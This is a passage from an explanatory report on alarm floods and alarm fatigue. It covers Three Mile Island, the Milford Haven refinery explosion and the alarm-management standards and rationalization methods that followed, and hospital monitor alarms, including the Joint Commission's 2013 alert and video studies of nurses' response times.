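Calvert Cliffs and Oconee also had fewer annunciators. They left some information to computer printouts, and a single alarm could cover a whole system, with the details shown elsewhere in the plant. Malone and colleagues thought fewer alarms probably made it easier to see a pattern in events, but they did not test this with operators.

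Burns and Roe, the engineering firm responsible for the control room, recognized during the design stage the risk of having too many alarms but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about problems with the control room, but the utility did nothing.

### The 52 alarms that were always lit

A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, or about one window in 14, even on ordinary days. These standing alarms were a separate problem from the flood of alarms during the accident, which lasted minutes and could have overwhelmed even a crew that trusted every alarm. Because of the standing alarms, the crew had been getting used to lit windows for as long as they had worked there.

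The operators may have become habituated to the alarms, since they saw the same lights on every shift without consequence. But nobody measured how they responded to new alarms before the accident, or compared them with a crew whose panel was normally dark. The figure also comes from one person's testimony. An operator may ignore a lit window because he knows why it is lit, for example because the machine is out for repair, and he could still be paying full attention to the other windows.

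Standing alarms do harm even when operators are fully alert. A new white light is harder to find among 52 others, particularly on a panel where alarms flash white on white. A window that is already lit also cannot light up again if its condition gets worse or develops a second, more serious cause.

A temperature reading provides better evidence that operators at the plant had become used to a warning sign. The relief valve, or another valve close to it, had been leaking before the accident, which kept the drain pipe hot. One procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, but the pipe often ran at about that temperature. Another told operators to close the backup valve if the pipe exceeded 130°F, but they had left it open even though the pipe had been well above that for weeks. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 230°F during the accident, and the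 recorded data reached 285°F. He thought the pipe was still cooling down from the relief valve's brief opening at the start.

Zewe's error is closer to the cry-wolf effect than to fading attention, because he saw the reading and explained it away. He had some reason to discount it, since a hot pipe had become normal, but 285°F was far enough above the usual temperature to be informative. Malone and colleagues found that the procedures did not specify what temperature was too high, or how much hotter the relief valve's pipe could be than the pipes from the neighboring safety valves.

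### How much the alarms explain

The fault became an accident when the operators cut back the cooling water. The President's Commission concluded that if they had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The flood of alarms explains this decision poorly, because the operators were watching the pressurizer level closely and did what they had been trained to do when it rose. A better alarm system would presumably have put high pressurizer level near the top of its list, drawing attention to the reading that misled them.

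Training and procedures explain much better why the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant described low pressure with a low pressurizer level. On March 28 the pressure was low but the level was high, because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. The plant's rules stressed that the pressurizer must not fill with water, and the operators believed that the core was covered as long as the pressurizer held water. They spent only 5% of their training time on simulators, where they might have practiced an unfamiliar combination of readings. A member of the utility's training department later agreed under questioning that the procedure gave no criteria for cutting back the pumps, so the operators relied on what they had learned about the pressurizer.

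An earlier incident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, supports this explanation. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell. The operators made the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island by interfering with the emergency pumps. No serious damage followed because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, one of the manufacturer's engineers warned in a memorandum that operators needed clear instructions not to interfere with the pumps. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island, and the manufacturer did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at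 its plants.

Because of the misleading light, the operators ruled out the valve. The plant had installed the light only after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, and had wired it to the signal sent to the valve. Believing the valve was closed, the operators looked for other causes and came to suspect a leaking steam generator. When they isolated that generator, the pressure in the reactor building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm their mistaken suspicion.

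The alarms could still help explain why it took over two hours to correct the error. About an hour into the accident, the operators knew that the pressure was low, that the pipe was hot and that water had flooded the sump in the reactor building. They had most of the clues but failed to connect them, and a stream of alarms leaves an operator less time to do that. The evidence for this is thin, though. After reading the interviews, Malone and colleagues found no sign that fatigue or distraction had significantly influenced what the operators did. They blamed "expectancy", the habit of interpreting new signs in light of recent experience, such as the leaking valve. But interviews are a poor test of distraction, because people cannot report an alarm they never noticed. The study also describes the need to keep checking one set of valves as a distraction that may have delayed the discovery that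 others were closed.

Malone and colleagues note that people new to the problem worked out that the relief valve was open, and they treat this as evidence that expectations had misled the original crew. But the newcomers had also been spared two hours of alarms, so overload could explain the difference too. The decision to close the backup valve, which ended the leak, may not have come from a newcomer. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

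The flood of alarms therefore probably made the accident longer and more confusing, but it was not the main cause. Suppressing 90 of the first 100 alarms would not have corrected the control room's most serious defects, which were missing or misleading information about the valve and the boiling coolant.

### What the inquiries concluded

The President's Commission, often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause, but the Commission attributed those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, and the control room. It thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident, and that a few fairly cheap improvements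 would have helped considerably. Given all these weaknesses, it considered an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable".

The NRC's own Special Inquiry Group, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 that the main weakness in reactor safety was management rather than equipment. The group had commissioned the Essex study, which reached the conclusion most favorable to the operators. In it, Malone and colleagues attributed the errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures and training, not to deficiencies in the operators themselves. They noted that the shift supervisor on duty had scored highest of all the plant's operators on the latest requalification exam.

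These three verdicts are not independent, because Essex worked for Rogovin's group and quoted the President's Commission in support of its own view. Essex was also a human-factors firm hired to look for human-factors problems. Its comparison with the other two plants is stronger evidence, because it shows that designers in the same years could avoid some of the defects. Essex also found that the control room met every human-engineering rule and standard that applied to nuclear plants when the room was designed. If a room with 750 unranked alarms could comply, correcting it would require new rules.

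### What changed in control rooms

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owners of nuclear plants to review their control rooms in detail and correct design defects. The NRC's action plan after the accident covered this subject under its own heading, *Task I.D*. Essex wrote the first manual for the reviews, *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980), and several of the people who wrote it had worked on the Three Mile Island study. The reviews covered the usefulness of the alarm system as well as the layout, labels and lighting.

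Other plants had similar problems. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reported that a review of control rooms at operating nuclear plants had found many design problems that could impair operators' performance. The GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) recommended improvements at the undamaged reactor next door. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, reviewers ranked the defects by priority and wanted the easily fixed ones corrected before the plant loaded its fuel. The owner of Hope Creek in New Jersey redesigned a panel to meet the new guidelines. Hope Creek's control room also let operators test whether an indicator's bulb had burned out. Three Mile Island had no such test for the relief valve's light, so a burned-out bulb would have looked the same as the signal for a closed valve.

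Other changes gave operators ways to manage an accident without relying on the alarm panel. The NRC required plants to show the relief valve's actual position and how close the coolant was to boiling. It also required a single display of a small set of safety-critical variables. Utilities rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as inadequate core cooling, before identifying the cause. These measures addressed the main errors of March 28 more directly than a quieter alarm panel would have. Numerical limits on alarm rates and formal reviews of every alarm came later, from refineries and chemical plants.

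It is less clear that the alarm floods have shrunk. The reviews were meant to find and correct design defects, and a control room with well-grouped, clearly labeled and color-coded alarms can still produce 100 of them after a turbine trip. Showing a reduction would require counting alarms in the same simulated accident before and after the changes. The case that nuclear control rooms are safer than in 1979 rests mainly on new instruments, procedures and training, and much less on any measured fall in the number of alarms.

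Digital equipment makes it easier in principle to reduce the number of alarms, because software can hide those that merely follow from another alarm or that don't matter when the reactor is shut down. But a 2012 survey of US utilities found that they were likely to modernize their control rooms only in part, leaving a mixture of old analog equipment and new screens. One failure could then appear both as a lit window and as a line on a screen, giving operators more to read unless someone redesigned the two systems together. The 2012 revision of the NRC's guide for reviewing such projects covers testing a new design and monitoring how people perform with it once it is in use. Such tests could provide the missing evidence if they recorded how many alarms operators received in a simulated accident and how many they acted on.

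## The 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion and alarm rationalization

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, did much to bring about numerical limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the accident led the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to look more critically at alarm systems and publish guidance on them.

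### The explosion

In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE traced the start of the accident to an electrical storm that morning. Lightning started a fire on the crude oil distillation unit, which shut down. This unit supplied a neighboring group of units that turned its output into lighter products. During the morning, staff shut down all of these except the catalytic cracker, which breaks up heavy oil molecules.

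An outlet valve on one of the cracker's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid into the vessel, and once it was full the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke at the outlet of a drum on the flare line, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapor. The cloud reached an ignition source about 110 meters away and exploded, about five hours after the storm began to disturb the plant. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

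In their full 1997 report, HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each alarm had taken a minute to deal with, the two operators on duty would have needed more than two hours, even with the work evenly shared.

The alarms' priorities did little to help operators decide which to deal with first. The system had 2,040 alarms and displayed 87% of them as high priority. If the alarms in the last minutes before the explosion had the same mix, about 240 of the 275 were high priority. Later guidance recommends ranking about 5% of alarms as high priority, which would have reduced that number to about 14.

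The operators did not notice that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. HSE found that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process, so they would have had to combine readings from different places while the alarms kept coming. They also had a false indication of a valve's position, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the cracker running when it should have been shut down. The flood of alarms in the last 11 minutes can't explain decisions made earlier in the morning, although the operators may have had too many alarms for much of the upset. The flood is a clearer example of overload than Three Mile Island, because two people could not have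 read an alarm every 2.3 seconds, however alert they were or however much they trusted the alarms.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommended limiting the total number of alarms to what an operator can monitor and documenting the response to each. Although the control room needed fewer alarms overall, IChemE also recommended a critical high-level alarm that operators could not overlook on drums like the one that overfilled.

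### The guidance and its definition of an alarm

Plants now draw mainly on three documents for alarm management. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, came out in November 2024. The US-based International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016 as *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*. Intertek lists the 2016 edition as current, but the American National Standards Institute's shop lists it as historical. By the end of 2022, ISA was beginning work on a third version. The International Electrotechnical Commission published its own standard, IEC 62682, in 2014 and the second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, in December 2022.

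These documents largely agree, but that is weak evidence that they are right because they are not fully independent. The chairs of the ISA committee led the work on the first IEC standard, and ISA then used that standard as the starting point for its 2016 revision. EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with its own guide. Two of them also have some official standing in Britain, where HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice and EEMUA 191 as a related document.

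ISA and IEC define an alarm as a signal that tells the operator about a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Under this definition, a message that a pump has started normally is not an alarm, even if it is accurate. EEMUA's guide has separate categories for such messages, including "events" and "prompts". Judging alarms by accuracy instead would let through many that require no action.

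### Target rates, and where the numbers come from

The targets apply to each operator's console, because a plant-wide count would hide one overloaded person among several idle ones. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiled them from the 2016 ISA standard and EEMUA's third edition:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
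| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms lit for 24 hours or more | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | more than 5% |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The gap between the limits keeps a rate that hovers around ten from counting as a series of short floods.

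The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the limit on the average alarm rate by estimating that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, act and see the measurement return to normal before handling the next alarm. This estimate is plausible, but some alarms take one minute and others an hour. It also fits badly with the threshold for an alarm flood, because an operator who receives nine alarms in ten minutes would already have about an hour and a half of work, although the plant is not officially in a flood. The two limits are compatible only if most alarms in an upset share a cause, so that one action deals with several of them.

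Other figures also look like judgments. EEMUA allows twice as many long-standing alarms as the two standards do, and earlier editions of its guide graded alarm rates in phrases such as "very likely to be acceptable". The IChemE Safety Centre tells smaller plants and other industries to adjust the benchmarks to their own situation. The centre's target that the ten most frequent alarms make up less than 1% of the total is close to unattainable if read literally. Even if all alarms sounded equally often, meeting it would require more than 1,000 different alarms to sound. The centre itself points out that in practice a few alarms cause most of the load.

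The experiments with unreliable alarms varied the share of alarms that were true, not how many alarms a person had to handle, so they do not establish a limit either. To find one, researchers would have to give trained operators the same plant upset at different alarm rates and measure how soon they found the cause. Without such evidence, an average of one alarm in ten minutes is a reasonable design goal, but it is doubtful that operators who cope with 10 alarms in ten minutes would fail at 11.

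The rates can also mislead when a plant averages them over a long period. On September 20, 2022, two workers died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after several units were disturbed and liquid overfilled several vessels. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, named the alarm flood as one of the safety issues in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The board reported 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire and said they contributed to delays and errors (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). In the worst ten minutes, 281 alarms sounded, according to AIHA (2024), a US association for workplace health specialists.

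If one console had received all of these alarms and had otherwise met the target of one alarm every ten minutes, it would have received about 52 every ten minutes during the 12 hours. Over a 30-day month, it would have averaged about 1.8 alarms every ten minutes and spent 1.7% of its time in a flood. Both figures miss the target, but neither is in the "poor" column. Several operators shared the real alarms, so the figures for any one console were lower still.

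In *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, CSB told the refinery not to judge its alarms by a single monthly average. It also asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to the standard, covering how many occur, how long each lasts, how many alarms it contains and its peak rate. In May 2025 the board voted to leave its request to ISA open.

### Rationalization, step by step

Alarm rationalization is a review of every alarm in a system to keep only those with a defined cause, consequence, required action and priority. The plant first writes an "alarm philosophy", which defines what counts as an alarm, how to rank alarms and who is responsible for them. Without it, different teams rank the same hazard differently. A facilitator then leads a group of specialists through the alarms one by one. Operators take part because the original reason for an alarm in an older plant is often unclear,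 and they may be the only people who know what anyone does when it sounds.

Take an invented gasoline tank that overflows at 10 meters. Staff fill it to 8.5 meters and empty it to 0.9 meters every day. At the highest possible flow, the level changes by 2 centimeters a minute. The team lists the tank's four alarms and asks the same questions about each:

| Alarm | Cause | If nobody responds | Required action | Decision |
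|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet pump started | Operator started it | Nothing | None | Delete, but keep a record in the log |
| Level above 8.0 m | Normal filling | Nothing | None | Delete |
| Level above 9.8 m | Pump left running, or valve stuck open | Gasoline overflows and may ignite | Stop the pump and send someone to close the valve | Keep, with a lower threshold |
| Level below 1.0 m | Normal emptying, or emptying past 0.9 m | Below 0.5 m the outlet pump is damaged | Stop the pump from the control room | Keep, but lower the threshold to 0.7 m |

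The time available for a response determines the threshold. To prevent an overflow, the operator has to notice the alarm and find the cause (5 minutes), and a field worker has to walk to the tank and close the valve (15 minutes). With *H* for the overflow level, *v* for the fastest rise, *t* for the time that the response takes and *m* for a safety margin, the highest acceptable threshold is

*H* − *v* × *t* − *m*.

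With a 30-centimeter margin for gauge errors and slow responses, the new alarm threshold is 10 − 0.02 × 20 − 0.3 = 9.3 meters, which leaves 35 minutes for a job that takes 20. The old threshold of 9.8 meters left only 10 minutes, so a true alarm about a serious danger would have come too late to prevent a spill.

The team then sets each alarm's priority. EEMUA's guide describes methods based on how severe the consequence would be and how soon it would occur. A gasoline spill in 35 minutes would rank high in most schemes, and a damaged pump lower. Priorities matter most when several alarms sound together, but they don't help if the team ranks nearly everything high, as the Milford Haven refinery did.

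Finally, the team documents the reasoning for each alarm, writes the response into the operators' procedures and removes the rejected alarms from the system. The review reduces the tank's alarms on a normal day from at least three (one when the pump starts, one at 8.0 meters and one at 1.0 meter) to none. A console's target of one alarm in ten minutes allows 144 a day, so 50 such tanks would have exceeded it before the review even with nothing wrong.

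Once the changes are in place, the plant monitors alarm rates and controls every later change. If an upgrade doubled the flow into the tank, the level would rise 4 centimeters a minute, and the 70 centimeters above the alarm threshold would fill in under 18 minutes. The response would still take 20 minutes, so the alarm would come too late even though no one had changed its settings.

Reviewing a whole plant's alarms in this way takes a lot of staff time. For an existing site, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the alarm load. It recommends a full review if alarm rates remain high afterwards, or immediately if the priorities are badly distributed. Fixing individual alarms would not have been enough at Milford Haven, because the alarms were wrongly prioritized.

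### Repeating and cascading alarms

A review decides which alarms should exist, but a justified alarm can still sound far too often. A "chattering" alarm switches on and off repeatedly because the measurement hovers around its threshold. If ripples in the hypothetical tank move the surface between 9.29 and 9.31 meters, the alarm sounds with every ripple.

A deadband prevents this by switching the alarm off at a different level. The alarm sounds at 9.30 meters but clears only when the level falls below, say, 9.20 meters, so ripples of a centimeter or two cannot set it off again. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm stays lit after the danger has passed and becomes a standing alarm.

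A time delay holds back an alarm until the condition has lasted for a set period. An on-delay of 10 seconds removes alarms caused by brief splashes and electrical noise, while an off-delay keeps the alarm lit until the level has stayed normal for a while. In the tank, the level changes by only a third of a centimeter in 10 seconds. The same delay could be dangerous for a pressure that reaches its limit within 20 seconds, because it would use up half the time for a response. EEMUA's guide provides default settings for both measures, but the time available to respond to each alarm should take priority over a default. Chattering can also mean that a sensor is failing, in which case a delay only hides the fault.

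These measures do little against an alarm flood like the one at Three Mile Island, where one fault set off many different alarms. Suppression by plant state hides alarms that are meaningless in the current situation. For example, the software shows a low-flow alarm on the tank's outlet pipe only while the pump is running, because the flow should be zero when the pump is off.

Grouping goes further by linking later alarms to the initial cause. If the pump trips, the operator sees one alarm, "pump tripped", and the system records the loss of flow and pressure as consequences. EEMUA's guide also covers "first-up" alarms, which identify the first alarm in a group. The operators at Three Mile Island had neither feature.

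Both methods depend on the software having correct data about the plant. At Milford Haven the control system showed the outlet valve as open when it was shut. A rule that hid an alarm whenever that valve appeared open could have removed the one sign that contradicted the display. Basing suppression on two independent signals, such as the pump's motor current and the measured flow, is safer. The hidden alarms should also stay in a separate list, where the operator can check them if the grouped explanation doesn't fit.

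### Evidence that fewer alarms mean better responses

A plant can easily show that rationalization reduced its number of alarms, since deleting alarms is part of the method. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests estimating the effect beforehand by applying the proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarm log. This is a good way to choose between changes because it uses the plant's real upsets. But the estimate is based on the number of alarms, so deleting a necessary alarm would look like the same improvement as deleting a useless one.

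The Toledo refinery's response has the same limit. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the company that now runs it rewrote its alarm philosophy, began analyzing alarm floods daily and monthly, and tracks every console that gets more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Staff review each case and decide what to change. These steps should reveal floods that a monthly average would hide, and CSB closed its recommendation. But they don't show whether operators would now find an overfilling vessel sooner. The refinery could test that by running the 2022 upset on a simulator with the old and new alarm settings.

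Before-and-after comparisons on a live plant can also mislead because managers usually start a review after a bad period, when the alarm rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Plants also tend to repair faulty sensors, replace screens and retrain operators at the same time. Major upsets are rare, so a year without an accident proves little. Better measures would include the share of alarms that operators act on and the time from the first sign of a fault to the right action.

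The strongest argument for rationalization is therefore that nobody can assess 275 alarms in 11 minutes, and that responding to an alarm that requires no action does not help. There is much less support for a particular limit on alarms, or for a fixed gain in safety from each alarm removed. The IChemE Safety Centre expects high alarm rates in normal operation to make operators doubt alarms and habitually ignore them. Laboratory results on unreliable alarms make this likely when alarms are often false. It is less certain that accurate but unimportant alarms have the same effect in a control room.

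### How a review can go wrong

The most serious danger is deleting an alarm that someone needed. In the invented tank, an operator may have used the 8.0-meter alarm as a cue to prepare the next tank, although no procedure mentioned it. The team can move that cue to a prompt or a note on the screen, but only if it asks the operators. An alarm may also be part of the plant's formal safety case because engineers counted on an operator's response to it when they calculated the risk of a spill. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore wants large redesigns to run alongside a hazard analysis that records any change in the credit given to an alarm.

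The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows the danger of a missing alarm, although that alarm had failed rather than been deleted. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reported that a drum flooded with liquid and its alarm did not sound properly. The investigators thought that a working alarm could have alerted the operators to the emergency. A quiet console would have looked reassuring, and the failure would have lowered the measured alarm rate.

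Leaving an alarm suppressed after the reason has gone has the same effect as deleting it, but without a review. Operators can usually "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which hides it temporarily. If they shelve it during a repair and nobody restores it afterwards, the next shift may not know it is missing. The usual protections are a time limit after which the alarm returns automatically, a visible list of shelved alarms, and a check of that list at each shift change. IEC's standard also covers monitoring for unauthorized suppression. Security teams have a similar problem with alert-suppression rules that stay in place after they are no longer needed.

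Plants also tend to end up with too many alarms again. An engineer can add one in a few minutes, and doing so seems prudent, but whoever deletes one takes responsibility if something goes wrong later. New equipment and hazard studies can each add many more. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that improving alarm systems "is not a one-off project", and that any system will deteriorate without continuing management. It wants every alarm change formally approved and senior managers to commit to regular audits.

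Written guidance did not prevent the alarm flood at the Toledo refinery in 2022, which came 23 years after EEMUA first published its guide and 13 years after the first ISA standard. The refinery already had an alarm philosophy. In 2019, after a plant-wide upset, naphtha, a light oil similar to gasoline, had begun to fill the same vessel as in 2022.

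## Hospital monitors and the Joint Commission's 2013 alert

The main rules on alarms in United States hospitals come from the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit organization that inspects and accredits hospitals. It published *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* on April 8, 2013, as number 50 in its series of Sentinel Event Alerts. A sentinel event is an incident that kills a patient or causes serious harm. Each alert covers one type of incident and suggests ways to prevent it. Accredited hospitals should consider the suggestions but may choose reasonable alternatives.

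### The alert and its recommendations

The Commission illustrated the problem with a death from the summer of 2010, which the *Boston Globe* had reported. A 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling tree branch. His heart rate rose rapidly and his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when a critical alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. By then the lack of oxygen had irreversibly damaged his brain, and he was taken off life support several days later. His alarms were true from the start, unlike the false asystole alarms that staff learned to discount on the observation unit described by Pelter and Drew.

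The Commission also gave three sets of figures:

| Figure | Where it came from | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 98 alarm-related events, of which 80 were deaths | Reports to the Joint Commission | January 2009 to June 2012 |
| 566 alarm-related deaths | Reports to a device database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | January 2005 to June 2010 |
| 85 to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention | A trade association's magazine | Spring 2011 issue |

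The Joint Commission's 2013 alert made 11 recommendations. It advised hospitals to list the devices with alarms in their high-risk areas, write guidelines for the default limits and for adjusting them to individual patients, and identify situations in which an alarm is unnecessary. Hospitals should also inspect the devices, train staff, replace single-use sensors on schedule and check that people can hear critical alarms. A team of clinicians, engineers and information technology staff should review alarm problems regularly. Much of this resembles alarm rationalization in refineries, but the Commission set no target for the number of alarms.

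### How reliable the figures are

Hospitals mostly report sentinel events voluntarily. In a footnote, the Joint Commission warned that the reports cover only a small proportion of actual events and can't be used to draw conclusions about how often such events happen or whether they are increasing. The share of reported events that ended in death, 82%, probably also reflects what hospitals choose to report, since a nurse who answers an alarm late and finds the patient well has little reason to tell an accreditor.

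The reports are more useful for showing what went wrong in the known cases. Someone had inappropriately turned off an alarm in 36 of the 98 events. In 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate, in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere, and in 21 the settings were improper. The counts add up to more than 98 because an event can have several causes. Alarm fatigue could explain some of the 36 cases, because staff may turn off alarms they are tired of hearing. It does not explain alarms that were missing or could not be heard. Depending on how far those two categories overlap, between 30 and 55 of the events had a cause that fewer alarms would not have removed.

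The alert also describes alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. That claim appears in a separate list of factors, which the Commission presented as additional to those in its database. The Commission gave no count or source for the claim, so it is much weaker evidence than the causes the alert lists with counts.

Investigators can also find it hard to recognize alarm fatigue after a death. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes another widely reported case from 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. The federal agency that runs Medicare took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. It may have been right, but staff would also have had no memory of the alarms if they had been too quiet to hear.

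The FDA's figure of 566 deaths comes to about 100 a year. The Commission cited no publication for it and noted that industry experts considered it an undercount. The figure could also be too high, since a patient who died while an alarm was malfunctioning or unanswered might have died anyway. It can't be added to the Commission's 80 deaths, because the periods overlap and the same death could appear in both databases.

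The range of 85 to 99% came from the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which develops standards for medical devices. According to GE HealthCare, which makes patient monitors, the magazine presented the range as experts' estimates. Later counts showed that it was a reasonable guess for some wards, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Earlier studies of adult intensive care had put the share of irrelevant alarms at over 70%.

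### Filming nurses in Philadelphia

None of these figures measures whether nurses respond more slowly after many useless alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues noted in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015) that there was little empirical evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, and they looked for it with video cameras.

The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Up to six small cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the patient, and the doors and windows through which staff could look in. Research assistants and a physician then classified each alarm as "valid" if it correctly described the child's condition. A valid alarm was also "actionable" if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation,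 or should have.

Among 2,445 alarms about the children's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were non-actionable. In intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable. On the ward, 87% were valid and none were actionable. Low-oxygen alarms in intensive care were less accurate, with 83% valid, but 39% needed a response. A more accurate heart-rate sensor would therefore have helped these nurses little, because the alarm limits were wrong for the patients.

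The researchers then measured response time, from the moment an alarm sounded to the moment the nurse entered the room or looked in. They included only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and compared them by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had produced in the previous two hours:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until half were answered | Until three-quarters were answered | Ward: minutes until half were answered | Until three-quarters were answered |
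|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, response times rose steadily with exposure. The pattern was less consistent on the ward, where half of the alarms in the highest-exposure group got a response within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the other groups, and the delay appeared only among the slower responses. In a statistical model, both groups with more exposure had slower responses than the lowest group in both units, but there was no significant difference between 30–79 alarms and 80 or more. The highest-exposure groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

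Bonafide and colleagues said that alarm fatigue could explain the results, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be keeping the nurse busy, or the nurse may know that the child is fine and just wriggling. The researchers had also deliberately looked for nurses whose patients had many alarms.

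The notifications were also uninformative. Most clinical alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor", not the type of alarm or the patient's condition. A nurse elsewhere on the unit had to interrupt her work to find out whether the alarm mattered. In laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues, distrust did the most harm when people could not check an alarm or were busy with other tasks, and these nurses had both problems.

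### The larger study

The group's 2017 study had enough data to consider several explanations at once. It covered 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit at the same hospital. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. The median response time was 10.4 minutes after adjustment for other factors, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), which reported these differences:

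| Circumstance | Median minutes | Comparison | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | Nurse caring for more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | One year or more | 8.8 |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| Child with an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 | No such alarm | 10.7 |
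| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. This contradicts the main 2015 result and is probably more reliable, since the second study was larger and accounted for other factors. However, the 2015 result was strongest in intensive care, which the larger study did not cover.

Most of the differences make sense if nurses weigh the expected harm of ignoring an alarm against the effort of answering it. Ignoring a lethal rhythm could do more harm. If a child has already needed help, the next alarm is more likely to be real. Parents in the room may notice trouble and call for help, so the nurse's visit prevents less harm. A nurse with several patients has to leave one to check on another. The researchers also thought that nurses make "intuitive judgments about the probability" that an alarm signals a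 life-threatening condition.

Workload alone could also explain many missed alarms. Each child's monitor averaged about 21 alarms an hour. A nurse with three such patients would get more than one alarm a minute, and if each took a minute to check, she would have no time for anything else. Some alarms sounded while a nurse was already in the room, so the actual workload was smaller, but she still could not have investigated them all.

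Experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as nurses in their first year, a result that is harder to interpret. They may have become habituated over thousands of alarms, learned to distrust the monitors, or been better at judging which alarms could wait. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) emphasized alarm fatigue rather than better judgment. It also reported that nurses were slower at the end of the working day, but reached the children with the 50 important alarms in about a minute on average. If so, their judgment was good overall, though 50 alarms are too few to show how often it would fail.

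The null result for the previous two hours does not rule out fatigue that builds up over years. Nearly all the alarms on such a unit require no action, so even a nurse who has had a quiet afternoon has long experience of useless alarms. Testing for slow habituation would mean comparing nurses on these units with similar nurses on units where alarms usually matter.

### How nurses decide without entering the room

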